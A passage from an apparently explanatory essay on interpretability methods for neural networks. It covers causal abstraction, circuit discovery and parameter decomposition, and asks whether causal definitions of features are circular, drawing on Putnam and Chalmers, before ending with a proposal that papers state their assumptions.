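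Their remedy is to require the condition to hold for every distribution over the detailed model's inputs, which they call a uniform transformation. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition without probabilities:

$$\tau\big(L_i(u)\big) = H_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau_U(u)\big) \quad \text{for every input } u \text{ and every allowed intervention } i$$

Here $L_i(u)$ is the state the detailed model reaches on input $u$ under intervention $i$, $H$ is the simple model, $\tau$ maps states, $\omega$ maps interventions, and $\tau_U$ maps inputs. Some distributions put all their probability on a single input, so a mismatch on one input can't average out. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) points out that requiring agreement on fewer distributions weakens the connection between the two models.

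The frequencies of the inputs no longer matter, but the analyst still decides which inputs are possible. For a language model, the set might be every string of tokens up to some length, and almost all of those are gibberish for which an algorithm like the one for IOI makes no prediction. A single mismatch also violates the condition. Researchers who want a graded score have to report the worst mismatch or choose a distribution of inputs to average over.

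Some unrelated models are still uniform transformations of each other. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the first model has a variable $X_2$ that copies $X_1$, and the second has the same two variables with no connection between them. If the only allowed interventions set $X_1$ in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second, the two models always end up in the same states.

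Beckers and Halpern object to the free choice of intervention map, and their stricter definitions derive that map from the state map. These definitions also require every state of the simple model to correspond to some state of the detailed one. The analyst still chooses the state map and the allowed interventions.

Beckers and Halpern use an object with a velocity, a height and a mass to show why the choice of allowed interventions matters. The simple model keeps only the object's kinetic and potential energy. If all three quantities equal 1 in metric units, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81, and doubling the mass doubles both. But fixing the mass alone doesn't fix either energy, since the velocity and height could still take any value, so the derived map translates this intervention as "do nothing" and predicts no change. The energy model therefore fails if the analyst allows interventions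 on mass alone, but passes if every intervention has to set all three quantities. Beckers and Halpern consider the version that passes sensible and useful, and say that which differences count as inessential is to some extent "in the eye of the beholder".

For neural networks, the state map is the bigger problem. Requiring agreement on all inputs doesn't exclude the lookup-table maps that fit any algorithm to a network, because those maps work on every input. The analyst still has to restrict which maps are allowed.

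### A set of nearby distributions

Requiring agreement on every possible input is usually too strict, and nobody could collect the data to check it. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, require agreement only on distributions close to the one they observed. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The analyst chooses the maximum distance, a radius $\varepsilon$. A radius of 0 gives the exact transformation, and as the radius grows the condition approaches the uniform one.

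They look for the linear state map $T$ with the smallest worst-case error:

$$\min_{T}\ \max_{\rho \,\in\, B_\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[e(T;\rho,i)\big]$$

$B_\varepsilon$ is the set of distributions within the radius, and $e$ measures the mismatch between the two routes under intervention $i$. Training alternates between shifting the noise in both models, within the radius, to increase the mismatch and adjusting $T$ to reduce it.

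The experiments use small causal models, battery manufacturing data and images of colored digits, but not the internals of a trained language model. On two linear simulations with no noise added to the test data, a map trained with a radius of 0 did slightly better than the robust map, which Felekis and colleagues describe as a trade-off for robustness. Once they added noise, the radius-0 map's error grew faster than the robust map's. On a non-linear simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, the robust map did better even without added noise.

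With every test sample corrupted, the errors on the two other datasets were as follows.

| Map | Battery data | Digit images |
|---|---|---|
| radius of 0 | 320.2 | 22,200.7 |
| radius from their theorem | 297.2 | 215.0 |
| best-performing radius | 268.4 | 48.2 |

The improvement on the battery data could be noise, since the standard deviations are about 140 to 170. The improvement on the images is very large, but partly because the map with a radius of 0 did so badly. An older method that fits the map by least squares had an error of 470.7.

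On the images, the theorem gave a radius of 61.69, but the best value was 20, which cut the error by more than three quarters. The theorem's radius is large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, and for $d$ variables it shrinks with the number of samples $N$ as $N^{-1/d}$. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so at that rate halving the radius would take $2^{768}$ times as much data.

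The analyst also has to supply the causal graphs, the allowed interventions and the intervention map, which Felekis and colleagues assume are known. The analyst must choose a distance as well, which would be difficult for text because two sentence templates for the same task can look similar to a person but have almost disjoint circuits in GPT-2 small.

### Learning the algorithm from the activations

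Both of these conditions test an algorithm that somebody has already written. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn one from measurements. They assume that the low-level variables, such as neurons, affect one another only through a few hidden factors, each determined by some neurons and influencing others. Keeping the factors and dropping the neurons gives a smaller causal model, which they prove is a uniform transformation of the original. The smaller model is therefore correct for every input distribution if the assumption is true.

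An added assumption about "anchors" makes it possible to find the factors. Each factor must have at least one neuron that feeds only that factor, and at least one that only that factor influences. If a neuron feeds only factor $Z$, the neurons it affects are exactly the ones $Z$ affects, so an anchor's connections reveal those of its factor. Under this assumption, the graph of connections between neurons determines the factors up to their order.

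The factors' values are harder to determine. Doubling a factor and halving it wherever a neuron takes it as input has no measurable effect. In general, any one-to-one recoding of a factor works equally well, just as "both" and "not both" were interchangeable in the XOR networks. If each factor is a weighted sum of neurons, only its scale and offset remain undetermined.

The learning program searches for the factors and functions that make the recorded data most probable. It rules out loops, requires anchors and limits the number of connections. Saulus and colleagues first ran it on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 known factors. For each simulated graph, they trained 60 versions and kept the one that fitted held-out data best.

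In 13 setups where at least one of the two steps (neurons to factors, or factors to neurons) was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Perfect recovery would give 1, but failure wouldn't give 0. In some setups, the true factors scored 0.64 to 0.70 after being mixed together by a random rotation, while the learned factors scored 0.73 to 0.93. In the weakest result, the learned factors scored 0.73 and the mixed factors 0.68, a difference well within the variation between graphs.

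Recovery failed when both steps were non-linear, and the correlation fell to 0.63. The theory predicts this, because the data then determine each factor only up to an arbitrary recoding, and a recoded factor can correlate weakly with the original. A measure that also detects non-linear relationships gave 0.79 with 64 variables and 0.70 with 16, so the program had still found much of the information.

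Saulus and colleagues also tested real networks, using five small MLPs trained to tell whether a number up to one million is divisible by 6. They recorded all 96 hidden neurons and set the number of factors to three. On the measure that allows non-linear relationships, the factors scored 0.72 for the concepts a person would expect, such as divisibility by 2 and by 3, and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number is even. Divisibility by 3 was much less clear, at 0.32. They note that a low score could mean that the network uses another strategy, such as a heuristic that works only up to a million.

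These comparisons have the same weakness as a probe, and Saulus and colleagues leave interventions on the learned factors to future work. The list of expected concepts came from people who know how to test for divisibility by 6. Nobody would have such a list for a protein-folding network, one of the cases that motivate the method.

The analyst makes some choices before the learning starts. The theory assumes that the analyst knows the number of factors, and Saulus and colleagues don't know how the method behaves if that number is wrong. The limit on connections depends on the analyst's prior beliefs about the structure. A trained network may not have anchors, and a few factors may not carry all the influence between its neurons.

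### Sorting prompts by the edges they use

Circuit research can drop a different part of the task, the assumption that all the prompts in a dataset belong together. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) first show that faithfulness can't test this assumption. They mixed addition problems with "entity binding" prompts, which list the contents of several boxes and ask about one box. They found a single circuit for the mixture, with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B.

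| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| an equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits hardly work on each other's task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. An analyst who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

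In one experiment, circuits found on one version of a task were run on another version, for example with three names instead of two, or a passive sentence instead of an active one. Across four tasks and three models, both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs, only one transferred in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two only partly overlap.

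To address this, they sort the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they score every edge and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. They then use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar sets, and run an ordinary circuit search on each group. The program is never given the task or version a prompt came from.

The method separated tasks well. It split a mixture of IOI and sequence-copying prompts for GPT-2 small into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. Within a task, the results were clearest for the seven pairs of versions where neither version's circuit transferred to the other. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random groups. The groups' circuits each clearly covered a different version in four of the seven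 pairs, and weakly in a fifth. Random groups showed such a split in two of the seven.

For the other 129 pairs, the groups weren't consistently more structured than random ones. The method therefore finds large differences but is unreliable for subtler ones, which probably include most of the cases where an analyst would need help. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms.

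The analyst still chooses the dataset, the circuit size and the clustering settings. When Rai and colleagues mixed versions of a single task, the automatic rule for choosing the number of groups split the prompts too finely, so they used as many groups as there were versions.

Every prompt also needs a counterfactual partner, as in MIB, so the analyst still chooses, for each prompt, which contrast the circuit should explain. Changing one name in an IOI sentence alters different information than changing one letter in a repeated sequence, so some of the separation between those tasks could come from differences in the counterfactuals.

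### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition goes further and needs no prompts for a particular behavior. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix $W$ into many simple pieces. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction of the incoming activations and writes one direction of the output. A second network, trained alongside the pieces, gives each piece $c$ a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every position in a text. The method then runs the language model with altered weights

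$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

where $v_c$ and $u_c$ are the directions that piece $c$ reads and writes. (A small remainder makes the pieces sum to $W$, and the method treats it as a piece with an importance of 0.) A piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is, and one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish. Training penalizes any change in the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, while keeping the importances low. It tries random values of $m_c$ and also searches for the allowed values that do the most damage.

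The pieces have to be removable in any combination because a weaker rule would accept a lookup table. Suppose a decomposition has one piece for each training text, chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text by itself. If the test only ever removed all the unimportant pieces together, this decomposition would pass perfectly and reveal nothing about the model. It would fail a test that removed arbitrary combinations, because pieces for other texts would interfere when left in.

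Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large text collection. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each position. Keeping only the pieces of nonzero importance raised the model's prediction error (cross-entropy) from 2.71 to 2.94, about its level after 12% of training.

The decomposition does much worse against a search for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 320 steps, it was 40.2. Some combinations of these pieces are therefore very important.

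Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every adversarial search, because an adversary can always combine tiny leftover effects into a large one. They have no firm rule for how much it should survive, but suggest considering which ablations a researcher would realistically perform and on which data, which brings back a weak form of the analyst's task. They also say that no principled, general measure of a piece's simplicity exists, and that the rank-one limit and the penalty on how often pieces are active are only proxies for one. The weights on the five terms in the training objective are also choices, as is ablating pieces to zero. Because ablation goes to zero, a piece that always supplies the same constant, like component B, counts as important on every input.

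An analyst can also choose directions in a layer by downstream sensitivity, meaning how strongly the output responds to them. A simple version averages the outer product of the gradient of the output $m$ with itself, $\mathbb{E}_x[\nabla m\,\nabla m^\top]$, and keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues. In the three-neuron network with $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, the gradient is (0, 2, 1) on every input, so this method finds one direction, in which the dormant neuron $h_2$ has twice the weight of $h_3$. Multiplying each variable's squared gradient by its variance leaves only $h_3$. But in the rotated coordinates $a$, $b$ and $h_3$, the same rule scores all three variables equally. The analyst must therefore choose the output, the inputs to average over and the coordinates. Gradients also measure only the effect of tiny changes, and removing a variable is seldom a tiny change.

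### The training distribution as a default

Most of these methods still need a distribution of inputs, and the training data are the obvious choice. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), an earlier version of parameter decomposition, defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behavior per data point over the training dataset. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) is likewise designed to use as few components as possible on any data point in that dataset.

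The training distribution is a good default because interpretability researchers don't choose it, so they can't adjust it until a favored hypothesis passes. Training adjusted the weights to lower the average loss on this distribution, which makes it the natural one for studying what the model learned. The distribution also covers many behaviors, so a component that serves all of them, like most MLP blocks in the comparison of six tasks, is hard to mistake for a specialized one.

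One objection is that people want to know what a network will do on the inputs it receives in use. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises this objection to shortest descriptions in general, since the best description of the training data may not be the best one after deployment. The coding scheme that determines what counts as short is also a choice.

Rare behaviors are the most worrying case. Suppose a hidden trigger occurs once in a million tokens, and a decomposition misses it so badly that the error there rises by 10. The average error rises by only 0.00001, while the decomposition of the Pile model already adds 0.23, so nobody could detect the failure from the average. The adversarial search wouldn't necessarily help either, because it searches for bad ablations only on the texts it receives.

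The default also makes features depend on a network's history. Two copies of the two-component network could have identical weights even though one was trained on $x = +1$ and $x = -1$ and the other only on $x = +1$. If each copy is mean-ablated using its own training data, component A matters in the first copy but not in the second, although the two behave identically on every input. That may be acceptable in an account of what training produced, but it is odd in an account of how the network works.

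It is also often unclear which data count. Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then by rewarding some of its own outputs. The later stages involve far less data but can change the model's behavior greatly, so an analyst who pools the stages has to decide how much weight to give each one.

I think the training distribution is the best default for a general inventory of a network's parts, because it is the hardest distribution to tailor to a hypothesis. It works poorly for safety questions, which tend to concern inputs that were rare or absent in training.

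| Method | Reference distribution | Output measure | Replacement values | Simplicity measure | Allowed maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction under all distributions | none, but a set of possible inputs | exact match of the simple model's state | the allowed interventions | none; the analyst supplies the simple model | any state map that reaches every state of the simple model |
| Abstraction under nearby distributions | the observed one, plus a radius and a distance | size of the mismatch between the models | the allowed interventions | none; the analyst supplies the simple model | linear |
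| Unsupervised discovery | the recorded activations | probability of the recorded activations | constants, in the simulations | number of factors, limit on connections | linear functions or small networks |
| Data-driven circuits | the dataset of prompts | logit difference | activations from counterfactual prompts | circuit size, number of groups | none; uses the network's own edges |
| Parameter decomposition | training text | change in next-token probabilities | pieces scaled down, as far as zero | rank-one pieces, few of them active | sums of rank-one matrices |
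| Downstream sensitivity | the inputs to average over | the output to differentiate | none; uses tiny changes | number of directions kept | rotations |

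## Whether the criterion is circular

The methods that fix no task in advance still require the analyst to choose inputs, an output measure or a class of allowed maps. Critics often call causal definitions of features circular because of this dependence. "Circular" can refer to several different problems, and the cases so far don't all have the same one.

| System | Choice varied | Held fixed | What passed |
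|---|---|---|---|
| compiled X-Proportion transformer | baseline | network, strings, output | the edge with the position codes, with zeros but not with resampling |
| GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement | sentence template | network, task, search method | two groups of circuits with almost no edges in common |
| MOS 6502 processor | which game had to boot | chip, kind of damage | 1,560 transistors for all three games, 186 for only one |
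| small XOR network | candidate algorithm | network, all 16 pairs of inputs | 4 of 56 formulas |
| untrained 410M Pythia model | alignment map | network, algorithm for IOI | the algorithm, with an 8-layer map but not with a linear one |
| network with three hidden neurons | patched direction | network, claim that the direction stores the input | $h_3$ and the mixed direction |
| two-component network, swaps | range of inputs | network, algorithm | A alone with both inputs, A and B with $x = +1$ only |

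### Four charges

Let $T(N, h, c)$ be 1 if hypothesis $h$ passes the test on network $N$ under the analyst's choices $c$, and 0 if it fails. For example, $h$ might be that a certain neuron stores the sum of the first two numbers. The choices $c$ include the behavior, the inputs, the baseline and the allowed maps.

| Charge | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| circularity | the test can't fail the hypothesis it assumes | $T(N,h,c) = 1$ for every network $N$ that gives the right answers |
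| relativity | the answer depends on the question | $T(N,h,c) \neq T(N,h,c')$ for some choices $c$ and $c'$ |
| vacuity | everything passes | $T(N,h,c) = 1$ for every hypothesis $h$ |
| non-uniqueness | several hypotheses pass | $T(N,h,c) = 1$ for two or more hypotheses, but not for all |

The baseline, the sentence templates and the games show relativity, because a part passes under one set of choices and fails under another, and nobody disputes either result. The XOR network and the three neurons show non-uniqueness, because several hypotheses pass. But 52 of the 56 XOR formulas fail, and so does $h_1$ on its own.

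Flexible alignment maps make the test vacuous, because with no limit on the map, every algorithm for the task fits the network. Even so, the test isn't strictly circular, since a network can give the right answers and still fail it, for example when a layer keeps only the sum of three numbers.

The criterion is strictly circular for the two-component network when the only input is $x = +1$. The base and the source are then the same input, so a swap changes nothing. Any network that gives the right answer therefore passes, no matter where the analyst claims it stores its input.

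Defining a feature as whatever passes a causal test doesn't make the test circular. If someone defined a magnet as whatever attracts iron, they would still have to hold a bar near iron to find out whether the bar is a magnet.

### When the hypothesis decides what counts as an intervention

A less obvious circularity can come from the definition of an intervention. An action is an intervention on a variable $X$ only if it affects everything else solely through $X$, and checking this already requires a causal model. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024) call this a "known circularity" in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*.

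*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers a reading that seems natural, on which an action counts as an intervention on $X$ if it leaves the other relations in the model unchanged. The paper proves that, on this reading, no action could produce data that falsify a model that matches what people observe when nobody intervenes. Suppose a model claims that a rooster's crowing causes the sunrise. Someone makes the rooster crow at midnight, and the sky stays dark. The relation between crowing and sunrise has changed, so on this reading the person did more than intervene on the crowing, and the result does not falsify the model. The paper also proves that no reading both avoids this circularity and meets a full set of natural requirements.

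Neural networks seem to avoid this problem because the code fixes which numbers feed into which. Overwriting a neuron affects other values only through later computation. But a variable in a candidate algorithm has no place in the network until an alignment map gives it one. If a swap gives the wrong answer during DAS training, training adjusts the map and leaves the algorithm fixed. The hypothesis therefore helps determine which operation counts as an intervention on its own variable, much as in the rooster example.

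The procedure is partly circular, and how circular it is depends on how flexible the map is. Restricting the map to rotations, or testing on unseen inputs, gives the hypothesis a chance to fail. An analyst who does neither has little protection against circularity.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose starting from a set of elementary actions and defining the causal structure so that each action changes the mechanism of only one variable. In a network, the obvious elementary action is overwriting one neuron, which makes $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ the variables of the three-neuron network. If the elementary actions are instead patches along directions, the rotated coordinates $a$, $b$ and $h_3$ are equally valid variables. The proposal avoids the circularity, but the analyst has to choose the actions.

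### Functions relative to a capacity

Relativity is the most common of the four problems and the least damaging. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part has a function only relative to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's pumping matters when we explain how blood circulates, while its noise matters when we explain how a doctor detects a faulty valve. Carl Craver argued similarly in 2013 that descriptions of functions and mechanisms depend partly on the perspective of whoever gives them.

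On both views, functions are still matters of fact, because once someone names a capacity, such as booting Donkey Kong, a part either contributes to it or doesn't.

*Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends a similar kind of relativity in the theory of causation. The philosopher James Woodward developed interventionism, which explains causal claims in terms of what would happen under interventions. He first defined causation relative to a chosen set of variables and later dropped that condition. The article points out that interventionism aims to define concepts that help people reason about how they could manipulate things.

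### Better and worse variables

Naming a capacity doesn't determine which variables should explain it. *Green and grue causal variables* extends a result by Spirtes, who showed that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. The neurons and the rotated coordinates of the three-neuron network are an example. Such cases suggest that no set is the correct one.

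Interventionists can reply that some variables are still better than others, and not just as a matter of taste. One requirement is that an intervention on the variable be well defined. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses total cholesterol, which fails this requirement. It is the sum of several kinds of cholesterol that affect heart disease differently, so "raise it by ten points" doesn't specify which kind to raise. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from?* gives a related condition, that a variable should have the same effect however the low-level system realizes its value. Other criteria favor variables whose effects are stable across circumstances, and sets of variables with few connections between them. Although the researcher's goal determines which criteria matter, whether a variable meets them depends on the system.

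These criteria help with some cases. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" scores poorly on stability, because another game may need the same carry. The criteria also set a stricter test for whether a neuron group stores $S_1$, the sum of the first two numbers. The inputs [1, 3, 5] and [2, 2, 6] both have $S_1 = 4$, so copying the group's activations from either one should give the same answer.

The criteria don't settle the dispute over the mixed direction. Starting from the hidden vector (1, 0, 1), an analyst can raise $h_1 + h_2$ to 5 by moving to (5, 0, 1), which gives an output of 1, or to (3, 2, 1), which gives 5. This looks as ambiguous as raising total cholesterol, but in the rotated coordinates (5, 0, 1) also changes $b$, and only (3, 2, 1) changes $a$ alone. Whether an intervention is ambiguous therefore depends on which other variables the analyst holds fixed.

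Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that interventionist standards select explanations at the wrong level, either too low or so high that they are "virtually vacuous". Suppose a pigeon pecks whenever it sees something red. "It saw something red" is a better explanation than "it saw something scarlet". But "it saw something red, or somebody tickled it, or somebody offered it food" covers even more of the cases in which the pigeon pecks, and is a worse explanation. Similarly, whether a network's layer is in one of the states that lead to the answer 1 has a perfectly reliable effect on the answer, but explains almost nothing. Some philosophers have since defended interventionism against the objection.

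*A model-based approach to the problem of variable choice* justifies variables on more practical grounds, by the limits of the available measurements, data and modeling techniques. Interpretability researchers probably choose many of their variables on such grounds, since neurons are easy to overwrite and rotations are easy to train.

A more radical position is that the choice of causal variables is unavoidably subjective. Causal inference needs well-defined variables first, so its results can't validate them. Whether obesity causes death depends on what would change a person's weight, since surgery, exercise and illness may have different effects. Similarly, whether an attention head causes a model to be truthful depends on what counts as truthful. On this view, researchers will keep finding that earlier interventions measured the wrong thing, because somebody always has to judge what a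 result means. The proposed remedy is to check samples by hand and publish the labeling instructions with the code.

The argument shows that people choose which hypotheses to test, but not that the results are subjective. For example, 52 XOR formulas failed regardless of anyone's judgment. Hand labeling can show that a variable tracks what people mean by "truthful", but not whether the network uses that variable. Even if two raters agreed about every input to the three-neuron network, they couldn't tell $h_3$ from the mixed direction, because both variables store the input perfectly.

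### Rocks, walls and alignment maps

The charge of vacuity is older than interpretability research. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, which is a list of states with rules for which state comes next. If so, implementing the right program can't be what gives something a mind, or rocks would have minds.

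*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the proof. From 12:00 to 12:07, outside influences such as radiation keep changing a rock, so its total states during those seven minutes, $s_1$ to $s_7$, are all different. If we define state A as "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and state B as "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$", the rock goes through ABABABA, and so implements an automaton that alternates between A and B. John Searle similarly claimed that under the right interpretation, his wall implements the word processor WordStar.

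Chalmers replies that an implementation must also match the automaton in unobserved cases. If the system *were* in state A, for whatever reason, it would have to move to B. The rock does so only under the conditions of those seven minutes. The mapping also ignores any state of the automaton that didn't occur. It therefore matches only a trace, the sequence of states in a single run.

He then shows that this reply isn't enough by itself. A rock with a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it implements every automaton without inputs, even in the unobserved cases. A system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every automaton with inputs that gives the same outputs as the system does for the same inputs. For example, suppose one machine always outputs 0, and another works out whether each input is a prime number and then outputs 0 anyway. With a dial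 and an input record, the first machine implements the second.

Theorem 1, the result about alignment maps, has the same structure. It requires that the network give the right answers and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so each layer in effect keeps a complete record of the input. Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument.

Chalmers's solution is to require separate parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, the state is a list of components, and each component must correspond to a distinct region of the physical system. The system must make the correct transition for every combination of component values. A contrived implementation is then possible only if every component records the previous values of all the others. With three components, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they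 are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times their original length. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could work this way.

The theorem gets around both parts of this defense. An alignment map can spread each variable over a whole layer, so variables no longer need separate regions. In the proof, every coordinate of the new description holds a code for the entire input, much like Chalmers's all-recording components. The growth of the records is no obstacle either, because the proof treats activations as real numbers, and one real number can hold a code of any length. (A real computer has limited precision, so the guarantee holds only for an idealized network.)

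Chalmers warned that if we drop the separate regions and let an "arbitrary global mapping" determine each component, we lose the sense that independent parts are interacting. If each variable must correspond to its own group of neurons, the theorem doesn't apply. But that rule would also exclude networks that plausibly run the algorithm, such as the trained two-pairs network, which matched the algorithm only after a rotation.

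Chalmers thought the rule might be too strict because, for example, a computer with virtual memory can store the same variable in different places at different times. He left open how far the rule could be loosened, and the restriction to linear maps is one possible answer. But he also doubted that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could set the limit, and anyone who restricts the maps on grounds of naturalness needs one.

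*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, namely that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Some interpretability tests, such as the circuit-first search on the XOR networks, check only traces. That search accepted far more explanations than interchange interventions did.

Geiger and colleagues agree with Chalmers that a minimal notion of implementation is useful, but they make it relative to a stated class of maps instead of requiring separate regions. Even a contrived map gives control over the network, so any reason to reject it must come from something other than control, such as a theory of which states are natural or an independent account of what internal states represent. They think people who feel that the network isn't really running the algorithm are reacting to a bad explanation, not to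 a failure of implementation.

### Several descriptions at once

A system that implements several automata is much less surprising than one that implements all of them. Chalmers points out that a computer can run several programs at once, and one program can run inside another. An observer can choose between the descriptions, but whether a given description is accurate is still an objective question. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, because the system might then have several minds.

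For features, the important question is whether the descriptions that pass the criterion conflict with each other. The 6502's three levels of description are compatible, but the claim that the three-neuron network relies on $h_3$ conflicts with the claim that it relies on the mixed direction. An experiment can distinguish the two claims. With $h_2$ held at 0, its value on every input, patching $h_3$ from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1 still gives 5, whereas patching the mixed direction now gives 1.

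*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls hypotheses that the available experiments can't tell apart an equivalence class, and asks researchers to state which class their evidence supports. Its example is two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Holding $h_2$ at 0 plays the magnet's role in the three-neuron network. The two XOR formulas with opposite labels belong to one equivalence class, so an analyst can report them as a single algorithm.

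Some researchers doubt that features have to be a network's true primitives. Suppose a network sorts pictures of red and blue cubes and eggs. One description uses two features, color and shape, and another uses four, one for each kind of object, such as red cubes. If the network treats all objects of the same kind alike, either description lets a tester check a few pictures of each kind instead of every picture. Even a list of every picture with the network's output would be a correct description, though a very long one.

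This view works well for checking behavior on familiar inputs, but the descriptions differ in what they predict about new ones. If the network is shown a green cube, the two-feature description suggests that it will still register a cube, while the description with four kinds of object predicts nothing.

Choosing the description that fits best can also be a mistake. Geiger and colleagues hold that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Suppose a network judges whether two shapes are the same, and its only error is to treat one pair of different shapes as the same. An algorithm that tests for sameness fits the network almost perfectly, and one that adds this exception fits it exactly. Under the second algorithm, the network never misjudges a pair, because the algorithm's variable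 means "the same, or this one pair". To say that the network got the pair wrong, the analyst has to prefer the algorithm that fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the analyst might do so because that algorithm is simpler, or because the network belongs to a larger system that treats its answer as an error.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that interpretability researchers adopt a habit from econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect also states the conditions under which its evidence supports the claim. They ask researchers to do five things:

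- Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
- Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
- List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
- For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what finding would count against it.
- Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Their reason is that scores such as faithfulness and IIA measure what changed after an intervention, but don't show why that change singles out the proposed mechanism.

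To show that the habit is missing, Lin and Liu audited ten papers, including those that introduced ACDC and the IOI circuit. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Three included a partial sensitivity analysis, and none had a full test that could have refuted its claim. Five presented a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three partly did so. One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so they don't treat the counts as estimates of how common the problem is.

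Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, which wouldn't show a section in the main text. The result could hardly have been different, so this part of the audit is itself close to circular.

The other counts from the 30 papers are also uncertain. Either 19 or 26 papers presented a score in place of assumptions, depending on the rule for settling disagreements. The coders agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.26) on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take this as further evidence that papers don't state their assumptions clearly, but it could also mean that abstracts are the wrong place to look for them.

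Relativity is the problem the proposal handles best. Stating the baselines side by side would have exposed the mismatch that made three search methods seem to fail on the compiled transformers. However, Lin and Liu's own example for activation patching wouldn't have prompted anyone to state them, because it doesn't mention the baseline or the inputs. It lists three assumptions: the circuit covers every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behavior. Lin and Liu do say that they aren't prescribing a fixed list.

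Disclosing assumptions helps with non-uniqueness only if researchers also look for other algorithms that pass the same test. Someone who found one formula for an XOR network could state every assumption behind the interchange test and still not know that three other formulas pass. Joshi and colleagues ask for the equivalence class, which is closer to what a reader needs, but nobody can list all the candidate algorithms for a language model.

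Disclosure can show that a result is vacuous, but it doesn't make the result informative. For example, a paper could honestly state that its alignment map may be any invertible function and report an IIA of 100%, and a reader who knew the theorem would learn almost nothing from the score. For causal abstraction, Lin and Liu list the assumption that the search finds genuine alignments and not artifacts, but researchers can't check this until they agree on which maps to allow.

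Lin and Liu worry that researchers may write the new sections as boilerplate, and they want reviewers to tell serious statements from perfunctory ones. That may be hard when a researcher runs a real test that is easy to pass. In their opening statement, they ask researchers to test or stress at least one core assumption, so researchers can pick the one least likely to fail. Among the seven choices that Mahale varied for the IOI task, the random seed affected the conclusions least and the metric affected them most. A researcher who varied only the seed would probably find a stable circuit and could report the result as a sensitivity analysis, even though a different metric might have changed the conclusion.
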